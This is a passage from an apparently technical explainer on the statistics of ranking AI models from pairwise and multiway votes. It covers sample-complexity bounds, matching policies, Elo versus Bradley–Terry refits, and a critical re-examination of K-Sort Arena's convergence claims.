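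Ben-Naim and Hengartner propose a preliminary round in which each of the N teams plays about N^(4/5) games. The top N^(3/5) teams then play a long final league. This reduces the total to order N^(9/5) games. For ten teams that means about 126 games instead of 1,000, and in their simulations the best team won 70% of the time under either format. A knockout needs only about N games, but *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) shows that it gives the weakest team a far better chance of the title than a league does.

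*The number of potential winners in Bradley-Terry model in random environment* (Chetrite, Diel and Lerasle, 2015) replaces the fixed upset odds with the Bradley–Terry model and lets every pair meet once. Whether the best player wins then depends on how many others are nearly as strong. If strengths follow a bell curve, the best player's chance of finishing first approaches 100% as the field grows, because a few players are much stronger than the rest. If strengths have a ceiling and are spread evenly up to it, about √N players can win, the same number as in Ben-Naim and Hengartner's league. A cube law for finding the winner therefore does not hold in general.

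### How the question changes the cost

The table assumes 100 models whose scores are drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 points. Each model gets the same number of votes, and the target is again 95% confidence and 80% power for the pair that matters. The gaps are averages for such a set of models, except for the 20-point tolerance, which was chosen rather than calculated.

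| Question | Gap that matters | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is first? | 36 points | about 1,500 |
| Which tier is each model in, if gaps under 20 points don't count? | 20 | about 4,700 |
| Which models are in the top ten? | 5.7 | about 58,000 |
| Which models are in the top half? | 2.5 | about 300,000 |
| What is the full order? | 0.035 | about 1.5 billion |

Identifying the winner takes few votes here because few models score in the top tail of a bell curve. Placing a boundary in the middle takes many more because scores are crowded there. Ranking all 100 models would take an impractical number of votes because the closest pair is practically tied. Tiers are the only entry whose vote count doesn't depend on where the models' scores fall, because the analyst chooses the gap.

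With other sets of models, finding the winner can take more votes than settling the overall order. *FlavourBench* (2026), a benchmark of cooking knowledge, scores models on 534 tasks. Its analysis dropped about half of the tasks at random, 5,000 times. The order of all models barely changed, with a median rank correlation of 0.95 with the full result, but the leader kept first place in only 46% of the draws. This happened because scores were well spread out overall but close together at the top. The benchmark uses tasks rather than votes, but the arithmetic of close scores is the same.

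For a top k, the size of k matters as well as the gap at the boundary. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, find the exact threshold for large fields under the Bradley–Terry model with random pairs. When all scores are close together, it comes to

votes per model = 8 × (√ln k + √ln(n − k))² × (174/gap)²

The two square roots account for chance errors in the scores on either side of the boundary. The top k is wrong if any of the k best models scores below any of the others, and with more models on each side, the largest errors are larger. The formula describes the worst case, in which every model sits right at the boundary. With 100 models and a boundary gap of 10 points, it gives about 11,000 votes per model for the top model, 32,000 for the top ten and 38,000 for the top 50.

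In the same worst case, allowing about 5% of the top 50 to be wrong cuts the requirement to roughly 13,000 votes per model, a third of what a perfect top 50 needs. According to the paper, a large k can be easier than a small one by this looser standard. For a long list, getting most of the top quarter right takes fewer votes than getting most of the top five right.

When all comparisons are equally noisy, finding only the winner takes slightly fewer comparisons than ranking every model. The obvious method runs n − 1 duels, each with a tiny error allowance, and needs order n log n comparisons. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) gives a tournament method that needs only order n. On a leaderboard, this reduction is minor compared with the differences in the table, which come from the gaps between scores.

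### What the bounds leave open

These bounds are good for predicting how the number of votes needed changes, for instance when the number of models on a leaderboard doubles, but they are nearly useless for deciding how many votes to collect.

One reason is the constants. Shah and Wainwright, unusually, state theirs. In their result, 64 ln n/Δ² votes per item are always enough, and below ln n/(49Δ²) every method can fail. The ratio between the two is 3,136. For 50 models in a narrow field with a 10-point gap at the boundary, the answer lies somewhere between 390 and 1.2 million votes per model. (Part of the spread comes from the standards, since the upper figure keeps the chance of error below 1 in 50¹⁴ and the lower one allows errors in a seventh of runs.)

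Negahban and colleagues' theorem for random pairs does not apply to a list of 50 models, because it would require comparing each model with more than 860 others. Their method still works at modest sizes. In their simulations with 400 items, each compared with about 60 others, it was as accurate as the standard Bradley–Terry fit. The theorem's conditions are assumptions used in the proof, not requirements for collecting votes.

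Two methods with the same bound can need different numbers of votes. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017) call both Negahban and colleagues' method and a penalised Bradley–Terry fit optimal for finding the top k. Chen and colleagues (2020) then worked out the constants and showed that the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit needs fewer votes whenever the scores differ by more than a small gap at the boundary. For noisy sorting and maximum-finding, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* that the best earlier upper and lower bounds could be arbitrarily far apart in extreme settings. They closed most of that difference, again up to a constant.

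A second problem is that every formula requires the true gap, which nobody knows before the voting. With 1,000 votes per model and an estimated gap of 10 points, the 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −20 to 40. Settling the order takes about 19,000 votes per model if the true gap is 10 points and about 76,000 if it is 5. A pilot round can rule out a large gap, but it can't give a reliable estimate of the votes needed to separate two close models.

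The Bradley–Terry model may also fit the votes poorly. Shah and Wainwright cite several older studies in which models of this type described real comparisons poorly. In the worst case, voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so there is no correct order. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, found many such cycles in recorded votes, including a set of 140,000 Arena votes.

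Many of those cycles could be noise. The Arena votes covered more than 1,200 pairs of models, or fewer than 120 votes per pair, which is enough to reliably separate only models at least about 90 points apart. For closer pairs, the majority will often favour the weaker model, and a few such errors are enough to make a cycle. The misfit also had little effect on the ranking as a whole. Averaged over pairs of the 46 Arena models that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ranked, the Bradley–Terry order agreed with 62.6% of the votes. Following the majority separately for every pair, cycles included, would have agreed with 63.7%. Between two neighbours, however, a difference of one percentage point equals about 7 Elo points, which is more than enough to decide their order.

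## How the matching policy and the rating rule change the speed

The bounds in the previous section mostly treat the pairs as given, but a leaderboard's operators can choose which models to show together. A good matching policy can reduce the number of votes needed by picking pairs whose result is hard to predict, so that each vote gives more information, and by no longer testing models whose positions are already clear. When many models have similar scores, nearly all of the reduction comes from no longer testing those models whose positions are clear.

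### Pairing similar models

The information in a vote, p(1−p), is 0.25 between equals, 0.23 at a gap of 100 points and 0.08 at 400. Pairing similar models therefore saves more votes when the ratings are more spread out. If ten models are evenly spaced over 270 points, as in the earlier table, a vote on a random pair carries on average 89% of the information of a vote between equals, so even perfect matching could save only about 11% of the votes. In a large field spread evenly over 1,000 points, the average is 53%, so close matching could save almost half.

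Close matching also has a drawback, because the votes have to link all the competitors. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) bounds how accurate the scores can be for a fixed choice of pairs. The bounds depend on the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records how often each pair meets. This eigenvalue is zero if the graph is disconnected and small if few votes link one part of the graph to the rest.

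For a given number of votes, comparing all pairs equally often is as accurate as any other design, up to a constant factor. The same is true of a star, in which every model is compared with one reference model, and of an expander, a sparse graph without bottlenecks. A path, in which each model is compared only with its two neighbours, is less accurate, and the gap grows with the number of models.

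Suppose 50 models of nearly equal strength share 50,000 votes. If the votes are spread evenly over all pairs, the 95% interval for the gap between any two models is about ±21 points. On a path, where each model meets only its neighbours in a chain, the interval between neighbours is also ±21, but errors accumulate along the chain and the interval between the two ends is ±149. In a star, where every other model meets only one reference model, the interval between any two of those other models is ±30. A path is therefore a poor way to find an unknown order, though it is good enough to confirm a known one.

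Maystre and Grossglauser (2015) ran into this problem in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, using a collection of 6,120 animated images. They compared each image with the two whose current scores were closest to its own. After a million simulated votes, the images' total distance from their correct ranks was more than five times as large as with random pairing.

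Random pairing avoids bottlenecks as long as every pair is allowed. If some pairs are impossible, the best policy is to give extra votes to the few pairs that connect otherwise separate groups. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, simulated 40 players in two groups of 20, with all pairs allowed inside each group but only one pair across. If the software picks at random among the 381 possible pairs, the connecting pair gets about 52 of 20,000 votes, which leaves the score gap between the groups uncertain by at least ±94 points. Choosing that pair much more often made the scores converge far faster. The best frequency for each pair depends only on which pairs are possible, so an organiser can compute it before the first vote.

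All these results assume that gaps in strength add up, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that under weaker assumptions, a connected graph may not be enough to recover the ranking. Suppose the better model wins 75% of votes whatever the gap. In a star, where each model is compared only with the reference model, every model stronger than the reference beats it equally often, so no number of votes can put those models in order. A leaderboard that uses a single reference model therefore depends heavily on the Bradley–Terry formula.

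### Dropping the settled models

Random pairing gives every model about as many votes as the hardest one to place needs, which wastes votes on the others. Successive elimination avoids this. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which each unsettled model faces a random opponent in every round. The software tracks each model's share of wins and an interval around it. A model leaves the pool once the interval shows that it is clearly inside or outside the top k or, for a full ranking, once its exact place is clear. After that, it gets votes only as another model's opponent.

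Each model then needs a number of votes proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is its distance from the nearest boundary that matters. The total number of votes is the sum of these terms, up to logarithmic factors. Heckel and colleagues also prove that no method can work with far fewer votes.

In the four-model example (1520, 1500, 1498 and 1400), random pairing gives all four models enough votes to resolve the 2-point gap. Elimination drops the 1520 and 1400 models early, which halves the total number of votes. On a leaderboard of 50 models with only one such close pair, elimination needs about one twenty-fifth as many votes as random pairing.

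How many votes elimination saves depends on which ranks matter as well as on the scores. If 50 models are evenly spaced and only first place matters, elimination needs about one-nineteenth of the votes, because most models are far below the leader. If the full order matters, it saves no votes, because every model has a neighbour equally close. Elimination also doesn't reduce the number of votes needed to separate a close pair. For finding the top k, Heckel and colleagues identify the worst case as a field in which the top k models are all equally good and the rest are all equally bad. No model is easy to drop in such a field, so choosing comparisons adaptively saves no votes.

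Heckel and colleagues prove that an algorithm that uses the Bradley–Terry formula can save at most a logarithmic factor in votes over elimination, unless some results are nearly certain. When results are nearly certain, one vote can settle a pair, and sorting needs far fewer votes than elimination. Relying on the formula can also cause errors. When they replaced some of the win probabilities with random numbers in simulations with ten items, two algorithms designed for models like Bradley–Terry often picked the wrong winner, while elimination kept working.

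The main practical obstacle to elimination is the size of the constants in the theorem's thresholds. With 50 models, a 5% error rate and a 10-point gap, these thresholds would keep a model in the pool for about a million votes. Heckel and colleagues found them very conservative and used smaller ones in their simulations, which would reduce this to about 50,000. The fixed-size test in the previous section needs about 19,000 votes per model. Elimination needs more partly because it checks the results after every round and has to be right about all the models at once.

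### Sorting

Sorting algorithms also choose each comparison based on earlier results. Quicksort picks one item at random, compares all the others with it, and splits them into a better group and a worse group. It repeats this within each group until no group has more than one item. With reliable answers, a pass over 50 models takes about 260 comparisons. The early comparisons connect all the items through a single one, and the later comparisons are mostly between items of similar rank.

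A wrong vote can send an item into the wrong group, where it stays for the rest of the pass. Maystre and Grossglauser show that the damage is limited under the Bradley–Terry model, because most wrong votes are between closely matched items. If the gaps between neighbouring items are about the same throughout the list, one pass puts every item within order log n places of its true rank, where n is the number of items.

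Their practical method is to sort the items repeatedly until the votes run out, discard the sorted lists, and fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. In the experiment with 6,120 images, Mergesort, a related algorithm, needed about half as many votes as random pairing to reach the same accuracy. Elimination can achieve a larger reduction in favourable cases, because each sorting pass includes every item, even those whose rank is already clear.

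More elaborate policies were hardly better. One popular rule always compares the two items with the closest current scores. It did well on simulated data, but on real preferences among 100 kinds of sushi it got worse as votes accumulated, because it kept comparing the same few nearly tied items. Bayesian methods, which choose the pair expected to be most informative, were slightly more accurate than sorting on simulated data and about equal to it on the sushi data. But they took 40 to 71 seconds to choose a single pair among 1,000 items, while sorting took almost no time.

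Sorting helps little when all the models are close in strength, because the votes are then almost coin tosses and the resulting groups and pairs are almost random. Adaptive policies for AI leaderboards include Arena's rule for choosing pairs and the method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, which runs a sequential test for each comparison in a sort.

### Votes on more than two outputs

A judge can also see several outputs at once and pick the best or rank them all. The usual statistical model for such votes is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry. The chance that a model's output is picked is that model's strength, 10^(score/400), divided by the total strength of all the models shown. For a full ranking, the judge picks the best, then the best of the rest, and so on. If the scores are 1600, 1500 and 1500, the strongest model comes first 47% of the time, and the other two are then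 equally likely to come second.

Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, give a formula for the information in a full ranking of k equally strong items. When the software chooses the sets at random, one ranking is worth

2 × (k − H_k) pairwise votes, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k

The same calculation for a single pick gives 2(k − 1)/k.

| Outputs shown | Value of picking the best, in pairwise votes | Value of ranking them all | Pairs implied by the ranking |
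|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 7.1 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 14.1 | 45 |

A pick is never worth more than two pairwise votes, however many outputs the judge reads. *Efficient and Accurate Top-$K$ Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for finding the top models. The number of picks needed is proportional to 1 + 1/m, where m is the number of items shown, and this hardly falls once m is large.

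A full ranking of four outputs gives much more information than a single pairwise vote, but less than six separate votes, even though it implies six pairwise results. These results are not independent. Each output takes part in three of them, so a model that happens to write an unusually good answer wins all three. The results also can't contradict each other, so if A is above B and B is above C, the result for A and C adds nothing.

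Software that counts the six results as six independent votes therefore reports intervals that are too narrow. If the models are equally strong, the number of wins a model gets within one ranking of k outputs has (k + 1)/3 times the variance that independent votes would give. For four outputs, the correct interval is 29% wider than the reported one.

The scores themselves lose little accuracy when each ranking is split into all its pairs. A ranking of four is then worth 3.6 pairwise votes instead of 3.8, and Hajek and colleagues prove more generally that this method gives nearly optimal scores. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, describe the choice between splitting rankings and fitting the full model as a trade-off between statistical efficiency and computation. With a few thousand votes, both methods are easy to compute,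 so a leaderboard has little reason not to fit the full model.

The published bounds agree that rankings require fewer votes than single picks. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of M-wise Data for Top-K Ranking*, find that the number of full rankings needed to identify the top items is inversely proportional to the number of items in each ranking. The gain is even larger for small sets, where going from two outputs to four nearly quadruples the value of a vote. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) covers adaptive methods and judges who rank only their top m choices. Its lower bound on the number of votes is 1/m of the bound for a single pick.

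Adaptive choice can also make multiway picks less useful. According to *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking* (2017), set size affects only one term in the number of votes needed. For n items in sets of l, that term is n/l, roughly the number of votes it takes to show every item once. Large sets therefore help when most items are easy to discard, but make little difference when the hard part is separating a few close contenders.

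None of this accounts for the judge's effort. A ranking of four outputs replaces 3.8 pairwise votes, which would involve nearly eight outputs, so it roughly halves the text to generate and read. But ranking takes longer than choosing, and people get worse at it as the list grows. Shah and colleagues cite advice to show no more than seven options. K-Sort Arena is one leaderboard that uses multiway votes.

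### Why online Elo never settles

Once the votes are in, the rating rule determines how much of their information reaches the scores. Online Elo wastes most of it. To see why, suppose a model plays opponents of about its own strength whose scores are known and fixed. If its score is too high by e points, the rule overestimates its chance of winning by about e/695. The score then falls by K × e/695 per vote on average, where K is the step size. But each result also contains chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the rule multiplies that by K as well:

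new error = (1 − K/695) × old error + K × chance

Each vote removes a fraction of the error variance, about 2K/695, and adds K²/4. The two effects balance when the variance is 695K/8, or about 87K. The standard deviation is then about √(87K) points, which is 19 at K = 4 and, as before, 53 at K = 32.

A refit of n votes has a standard error of 347/√n, so the fluctuation in online Elo equals the error of a refit of about 1,390/K votes. If a model has 10,000 votes, online Elo with K = 32 rates it about as accurately as a refit of 43 of those votes would.

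An initial error in the score halves about every 482/K votes, or every 15 votes at K = 32 and every 120 at K = 4. A new model that starts 200 points too low needs about 65 votes at K = 32 to get within 10 points of its correct score on average, and about 520 at K = 4.

On a real leaderboard the opponents' scores fluctuate too, so the error in the gap between two closely matched models has a variance of about 174K, twice that of the error in one score. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* proves a bound for leagues of any size with random pairing. When scores are close and K is small, the bound puts the average variance of the gaps between 174K and 348K.

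Online Elo scores are also slightly biased. In the same paper's simulations, they exaggerated the difference between two unequal players on average. The simulations used a step equivalent to K = 350 to make the effect visible, and the bias is much smaller at the usual values of K. The predicted chances of winning are still correct on average.

These fluctuations can also make the matching policy less effective. At K = 32, the estimated gap between two models is typically off by about 75 points, so software that uses these scores to find opponents of similar strength will often choose the wrong ones.

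### Rating rules that settle

Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti point out that online Elo is a standard optimisation method, stochastic gradient descent, with a fixed step. Each vote moves the scores a little in the direction that makes its result more probable under the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that the average of the scores over time, after an initial period, comes close to the true scores even though the latest scores keep moving. A small bias proportional to the step remains, and the rest of the squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of votes. With a suitably small step, their error bound nearly matches the best ones for fitting all the votes together. (The proof caps the scores at a maximum, which real systems rarely do.)

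In the simple case above, the average of the running scores over n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n for any small step size K, the same as a refit. The running scores together therefore retain the information in old votes, though the latest score alone reflects little of it.

LMSYS used a similar remedy before it gave up online Elo. The ratings varied too much, and it could not find a K that kept them stable while letting new models rise quickly. It then shuffled the recorded votes into 1,000 orders and ran online Elo on each. Combining the runs gave stable scores, very close to those from the Bradley–Terry fit it used afterwards. But the intervals were too wide, because they measured how much a single run fluctuates rather than how uncertain the combined score was.

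Another remedy is to shrink the step as votes accumulate. In the simple case, a step of 695/n at the nth vote gives the same standard error as a refit. This step falls to 32 at about the 22nd vote, 4 at about the 174th and 0.07 by the 10,000th. The US chess federation similarly lowers K as a player completes more games. But the rule is sensitive to the size of the first step. With a step of 174/n, a quarter of the right size, a model that starts 200 points too low is still about 16 points too low after 10,000 votes.

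Bayesian updates set the step according to how uncertain the ratings are. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players in online games, stores an uncertainty along with each player's estimated skill. A result changes an uncertain estimate a lot and a well-established one only a little, and it counts for less if the opponent's skill is uncertain. On the Elo scale, the step is roughly the square of the uncertainty divided by 174. A new model with an uncertainty of 200 points starts with a step of about 230. After 100 votes against opponents with well-established ratings, its uncertainty is 34 points and the step is about 7.

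The table shows the typical error for a new model that starts 200 points too low and plays well-known opponents of similar strength. The figures come from the formulas above.

| Rating rule | After 100 votes | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Elo, K = 32 | 53 points | 53 | 53 |
| Online Elo, K = 4 | 113 | 19 | 19 |
| Average of all scores so far, K = 32 | 52 | 12 | 3.5 |
| Bayesian update, starting uncertainty 200 | 34 | 11 | 3.5 |
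| Joint refit | 35 | 11 | 3.5 |

On a real leaderboard, a joint refit has the further advantage of re-evaluating every old vote whenever any score changes. The other rules use only the scores at the time of the vote. If a model loses to an opponent that is badly underrated at that point, its score drops too far, and that update is never revised.

If models change, perhaps because a developer updates one without renaming it, online Elo can follow them, but only by letting its scores keep fluctuating. TrueSkill's scores also keep fluctuating, because it adds a little uncertainty before each match to allow for changes in skill. Suppose the software adds a variance of 16, which means assuming that a model's true score drifts by about 4 points per vote. The uncertainty then never falls below about 37 points, and the rule eventually behaves like online Elo with K = 8. Even if the model never changes,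 its score still fluctuates by about 26 points.

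## Simulations with a known true ranking

In a simulation, the researcher chooses a true ranking, generates votes from it, and counts how many votes it takes for the estimated ranking to match. Simulations are easy to repeat, and the researcher can change the matching policy or the rating rule while keeping everything else the same. But the researcher also has to decide how far apart the models are and how often voters err, and those two choices can change the number of votes needed by a factor of more than a thousand.

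### The claim of a 16-fold speed-up

*K-Sort Arena* reports that its method converges 16.3 times faster than the Elo system. The method differs from ordinary Elo in three ways. Voters rank four images or videos at a time instead of choosing between two. The scores come from a Bayesian update similar to TrueSkill's. A matching rule picks the models for each vote, whereas the Elo baseline picks them at random.

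With 50 models of preset rank, Elo needed 11,692 pairwise votes before its order was right and stayed right, and K-Sort needed 716 four-way votes. Some smaller runs change fewer things at once:

| Rating rule | Outputs per vote | Matching | Votes to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Elo | 2 | random | 11,692 |
| Bayesian update | 2 | K-Sort's rule | about 1,500 |
| Bayesian update | 4 | K-Sort's rule | 716 |
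| Bayesian update | 4 | random | more than 3,000 |

Showing four outputs instead of two roughly halved the number of votes needed. With six outputs, the error fell faster at first, but small fluctuations near the end cancelled most of the gain, so the platform shows four. Always matching the most similar models, as TrueSkill does, did not produce a stable order either. When 5% of the simulated votes contradicted the preset ranks, the pairwise version of K-Sort needed about 2,000 votes instead of 1,500.

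Another run added a new model to a finished ranking of 50. The model started in 51st place, and its true rank was 31st. It got there after about 30 votes, because the program always puts the model with the fewest comparisons into the next vote.

### What the ratio counts

The figure of 16.3 divides pairwise votes by four-way votes, which are not the same unit. One ranking of four outputs implies six pairwise results, so 716 rankings imply 4,296 of them. Other ways of counting the cost give other ratios:

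| Measure of cost | Elo | K-Sort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 11,692 | 716 | 16.3 |
| Outputs to generate and look at | 23,384 | 2,864 | 8.2 |
| Clicks (one per pairwise vote, four per ranking) | 11,692 | 2,864 | 4.1 |
| Pairwise results | 11,692 | 4,296 | 2.7 |

K-Sort does better on every measure. Counting votes is also reasonable, because people take in images faster than text, so ranking four images may not take much longer than comparing two. *K-Sort Arena* measured voting times for ten trained participants with two, four and six outputs, and describes the extra effort for four as acceptable. The difference matters even less with long prompts, because voters spend most of their time reading the prompt. If a four-way vote takes twice as long as a pairwise one, K-Sort still saves seven-eighths of the voters' time in this simulation. The argument is much weaker for chatbots, where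 the voter would have to read four long answers.

The choice of baseline is harder to defend. The paper presents online Elo with random pairing as Chatbot Arena's method, but Arena had replaced online Elo with a joint refit in December 2023, the year before the paper came out. None of the runs applies such a refit to random pairwise votes, so the experiments can't show how much faster K-Sort is than the method Arena was using by then.

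### Votes without errors

The headline comparison almost certainly used error-free votes. Online Elo keeps fluctuating as long as results are partly random, so with noisy votes its ranking would not have become permanently correct. The ranking did not settle in the paper's test with 5% errors.

If the better model wins every time, ranking is a sorting problem, and merge sort puts 50 models in order with at most 237 pairwise comparisons. K-Sort needed three times as many votes, and each of its votes compared four models. Under the same assumption, a binary search can place a new model among 50 ranked ones in at most six pairwise votes. It compares the new model with the middle one, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on.

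Random pairing does especially badly in this setting. Only a direct vote can show which of two neighbours in the true order is better, because each of the other 48 models either beats both or loses to both. Random pairing therefore has to draw all 49 neighbouring pairs from the 1,225 possible pairs.

Mathematicians call this the coupon-collector problem, after the collector who keeps buying packets in the hope of completing a set. When k neighbouring pairs are still missing, the chance that the next vote shows one of them is k/1,225, so the average wait is 1,225/k votes. Adding up the waits gives

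1,225 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/49) ≈ 5,500 votes

The last missing pair alone takes 1,225 votes on average. Nearly half of Elo's 11,692 votes are therefore due to the random draw, and a rating rule could have avoided them only by lucky guesses. The total also has a standard deviation of about 1,600 votes across runs, but the paper gives one figure for each method and no range.

A schedule that never repeats a pair covers all 1,225 pairs in 1,225 votes, less than a quarter of what random pairing needs, without using any information about the models. With realistic votes, this advantage almost disappears. If each pair needs 100 votes, for example, 122,500 random draws give each pair 100 votes, give or take about 10, which is nearly as good as a perfectly even schedule.

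The same calculation helps explain why the four-way version with random matching was still unstable after 3,000 votes. Each four-way vote shows six pairs, so about 900 random votes are enough to show every neighbouring pair at least once. By 3,000 votes, each pair has appeared about 15 times, which is enough to settle the order even if 5% of the results are wrong. The instability therefore came from the rating rule rather than a lack of votes, probably because the Bayesian update assumes noisy votes and moves the scores only a little after each win, even though a win in this simulation is conclusive.

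The test with 5% errors is hardly more realistic, because the weaker model wins 5% of the time whoever it faces. For two neighbours, that means a gap of about 511 Elo points (400 × log₁₀(0.95/0.05) = 511). If every neighbouring pair were that far apart, 50 models would span about 25,000 points. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing leaderboard where 39 AI models span 346 points, an average gap of 9. With a 9-point gap, the weaker neighbour wins 48.7% of the votes.

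### The printed matching formula

K-Sort's matching rule first takes the model with the fewest comparisons so far. It then adds the three opponents with the highest value of

U = |S₁ − S₂| + α × √(ln n / n₁₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the two models' scores, n is the number of votes so far, n₁₂ is the number of times the two models have been paired, and α is usually 1. The second term is a bonus for models that have rarely been paired. According to the accompanying text, the first term favours models of similar skill, but as printed it does the opposite, because U rises with the difference in score.

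Scores on the platform's image leaderboard run from about 16 to 31, so the first term can be as large as 15, but after 1,800 votes the bonus for a pair compared once is only 2.7. The formula as printed would therefore mostly match the strongest models with the weakest.

A minus sign is probably missing. *K-Sort Eval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, uses a similar term with a minus sign in front, which does favour close opponents.

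The sign may not have mattered much in the simulation. The bonus is infinite for a pair that has never met, so if the counts start at zero, the rule shows every pair once before the scores affect which pairs it chooses. With 50 models and two outputs per vote, this takes 1,225 votes, and the order is then fully determined if the votes contain no errors. The reported convergence at about 1,500 votes fits this explanation. Much of the gain from "smart" matching may therefore have come from not repeating pairs.

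*K-Sort Arena* also offers a proof that its rule is better than random selection. The proof relies on a theorem about multi-armed bandits, problems in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The theorem bounds how much reward the player loses compared with always choosing the best option. But a ranking needs votes on many different pairs, with no single best pair to keep choosing, and the theorem does not bound the number of votes needed to reach the correct ranking.

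### The same method with real votes

*K-Sort Arena* appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, and the platform has continued to collect votes. Its real leaderboard tests the claim better than the simulation does. Li and colleagues report that the platform has gathered more than 1,800 four-way votes on 35 image models, 2.5 times the number needed to rank 50 models perfectly in the simulation.

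The real ranking is far from settled. In the September 2025 version, a typical model's estimated strength has a standard error of about 0.67 on the platform's scale. The gap between two models therefore has a standard error of about 0.95, and must be at least about 1.9 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. None of the 35 gaps between neighbouring models is that large, and 29 are smaller than the standard error of a single model.

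Even these standard errors are too small, because the update treats the six pairwise results implied by each ranking as independent. Counting each ranking of four as 3.8 pairwise votes, a rough conversion to Elo points gives each model an interval of about ±35 points at best. The order also depends on how certain the estimates are, because the platform ranks models by their estimated strength minus three standard errors. This puts the image generator Aurora sixth, although its estimated strength is higher than that of the models in fourth and fifth.

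*K-Sort Eval* replaces the human voters with an AI model that judges images. To place a new image generator, the software compares its outputs with stored groups of four that people have already ranked, and stops when the standard error falls below 0.75. In 100 trials, this took fewer than 90 comparisons 91% of the time for images and 93% for videos. That limit is about three times the 30 votes in the simulation, and the remaining uncertainty is still larger than most gaps between neighbouring models.

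For five image models already on the leaderboard, the resulting scores were within 0.1 of the original ones. Li and colleagues built part of this agreement into the method. They kept only stored votes whose order was close to the leaderboard's, and this filter and a safety filter left 500 votes. They also gave the AI judge's verdict less weight when its ranking differed from the human one, and tuned two settings on one of the five models. The experiment shows that the method can reproduce the leaderboard efficiently, but it is not independent evidence that the leaderboard is right.

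### Matching with noisier votes

Other simulations draw their votes from the Bradley–Terry model, so the closer two items are in strength, the more votes it takes to tell which is better. Smarter matching still reduces the number of votes needed, but by much less than in the error-free test.

In *Inclusion Arena*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 models with scores spread over 1,000 points and gave them 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 votes. They limited votes to pairs whose scores differed by less than a chosen threshold, except for some votes outside it to imitate real conditions. The results were most accurate at a threshold of about 150 points, where each model has around 30 possible opponents. A much lower threshold leaves the comparison graph poorly connected, and a higher one wastes votes on predictable comparisons.

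Wang and colleagues also calculated the total variance of the scores. Compared with random pairing, the best threshold lowered it by 37% with 10,000 votes and by 32% with a million. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes, random pairing would need about 1.5 to 1.6 times as many votes for the same accuracy. Perfect matching could save almost half the votes in a field this wide, so the best threshold achieved most of the possible gain.

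None of these budgets comes close to producing an exact order. With 100,000 votes, each model gets 2,000 votes and its rating has an interval of roughly ±15 points, while neighbouring models are only 10 points apart on average. Ranking every model correctly would take on the order of a million votes.

Plomecka and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and Kaggle, rank AI models by having them play games against each other. Their scheduler starts with a fixed number of games for every pair and regularly refits a Bradley–Terry model. Once the fit shows with more than 95% confidence which of two AI models is better, the scheduler reduces the number of games still planned for that pair, and it cancels them all as the confidence approaches 100%.

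In simulations with 10 to 50 models, the scheduler saved between 62% and 76% of the games. It saved 70% to 77% in five other settings with 30 models each, which varied the spread of the scores, the share of draws and the advantage of moving first. When the scheduler was more than 95% confident about the order of a pair, the order was correct 99.87% of the time.

The scheduler loses some accuracy, however. In the setting with a standard deviation of 220 points between models, the full schedule used 40 games per pair, or 17,400 in total, and put about 8 of the 435 pairs in the wrong order. The scheduler used about 4,900 games and got about 12 pairs wrong.

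Choosing games adaptively saves less at equal accuracy. With scores like these, the number of misordered pairs is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games, so an even schedule would reach 12 wrong pairs after about 6,900 games. By this estimate, the adaptive schedule saves about 30%, close to what Wang and colleagues found. The rest of the reported 72% comes from accepting a slightly worse ranking, which can be sensible when games between AI models cost money.

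K-Sort's 716 votes is a small number compared with these results. Plomecka and colleagues had fewer models than K-Sort and a wide spread of strengths, but 17,400 games still didn't produce a perfect order.

A further simulation shows that a leaderboard can underrate strong models when they join. It removed each of the leaderboard's 39 real models in turn and then added it back, drawing the results of its games from ratings fitted to the real results. The scheduler scheduled an average of 5,264 games per model across ten types of game. This brought the models about twice as close to their original ranks as spreading the same number of games evenly did, but the three strongest models still ended 61 to 71 points below their original ratings.

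Plomecka and colleagues traced this bias to the choice of opponents. A model's strength differs from game to game, so no single rating fits all its results, and the fitted rating depends on which opponents it meets most often. The scheduler quickly drops one-sided pairings, and the remaining close games pull strong models' ratings towards the middle. More games chosen this way would not correct the bias, which would be hard to notice on a real leaderboard, where the true rating is unknown.

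### Comparing ranking methods

The simulations by Lanctot and colleagues mostly compare ways of turning results into a ranking. Twelve of the 17 methods choose the agents at random, so differences among these twelve come mainly from how they calculate the ranking.

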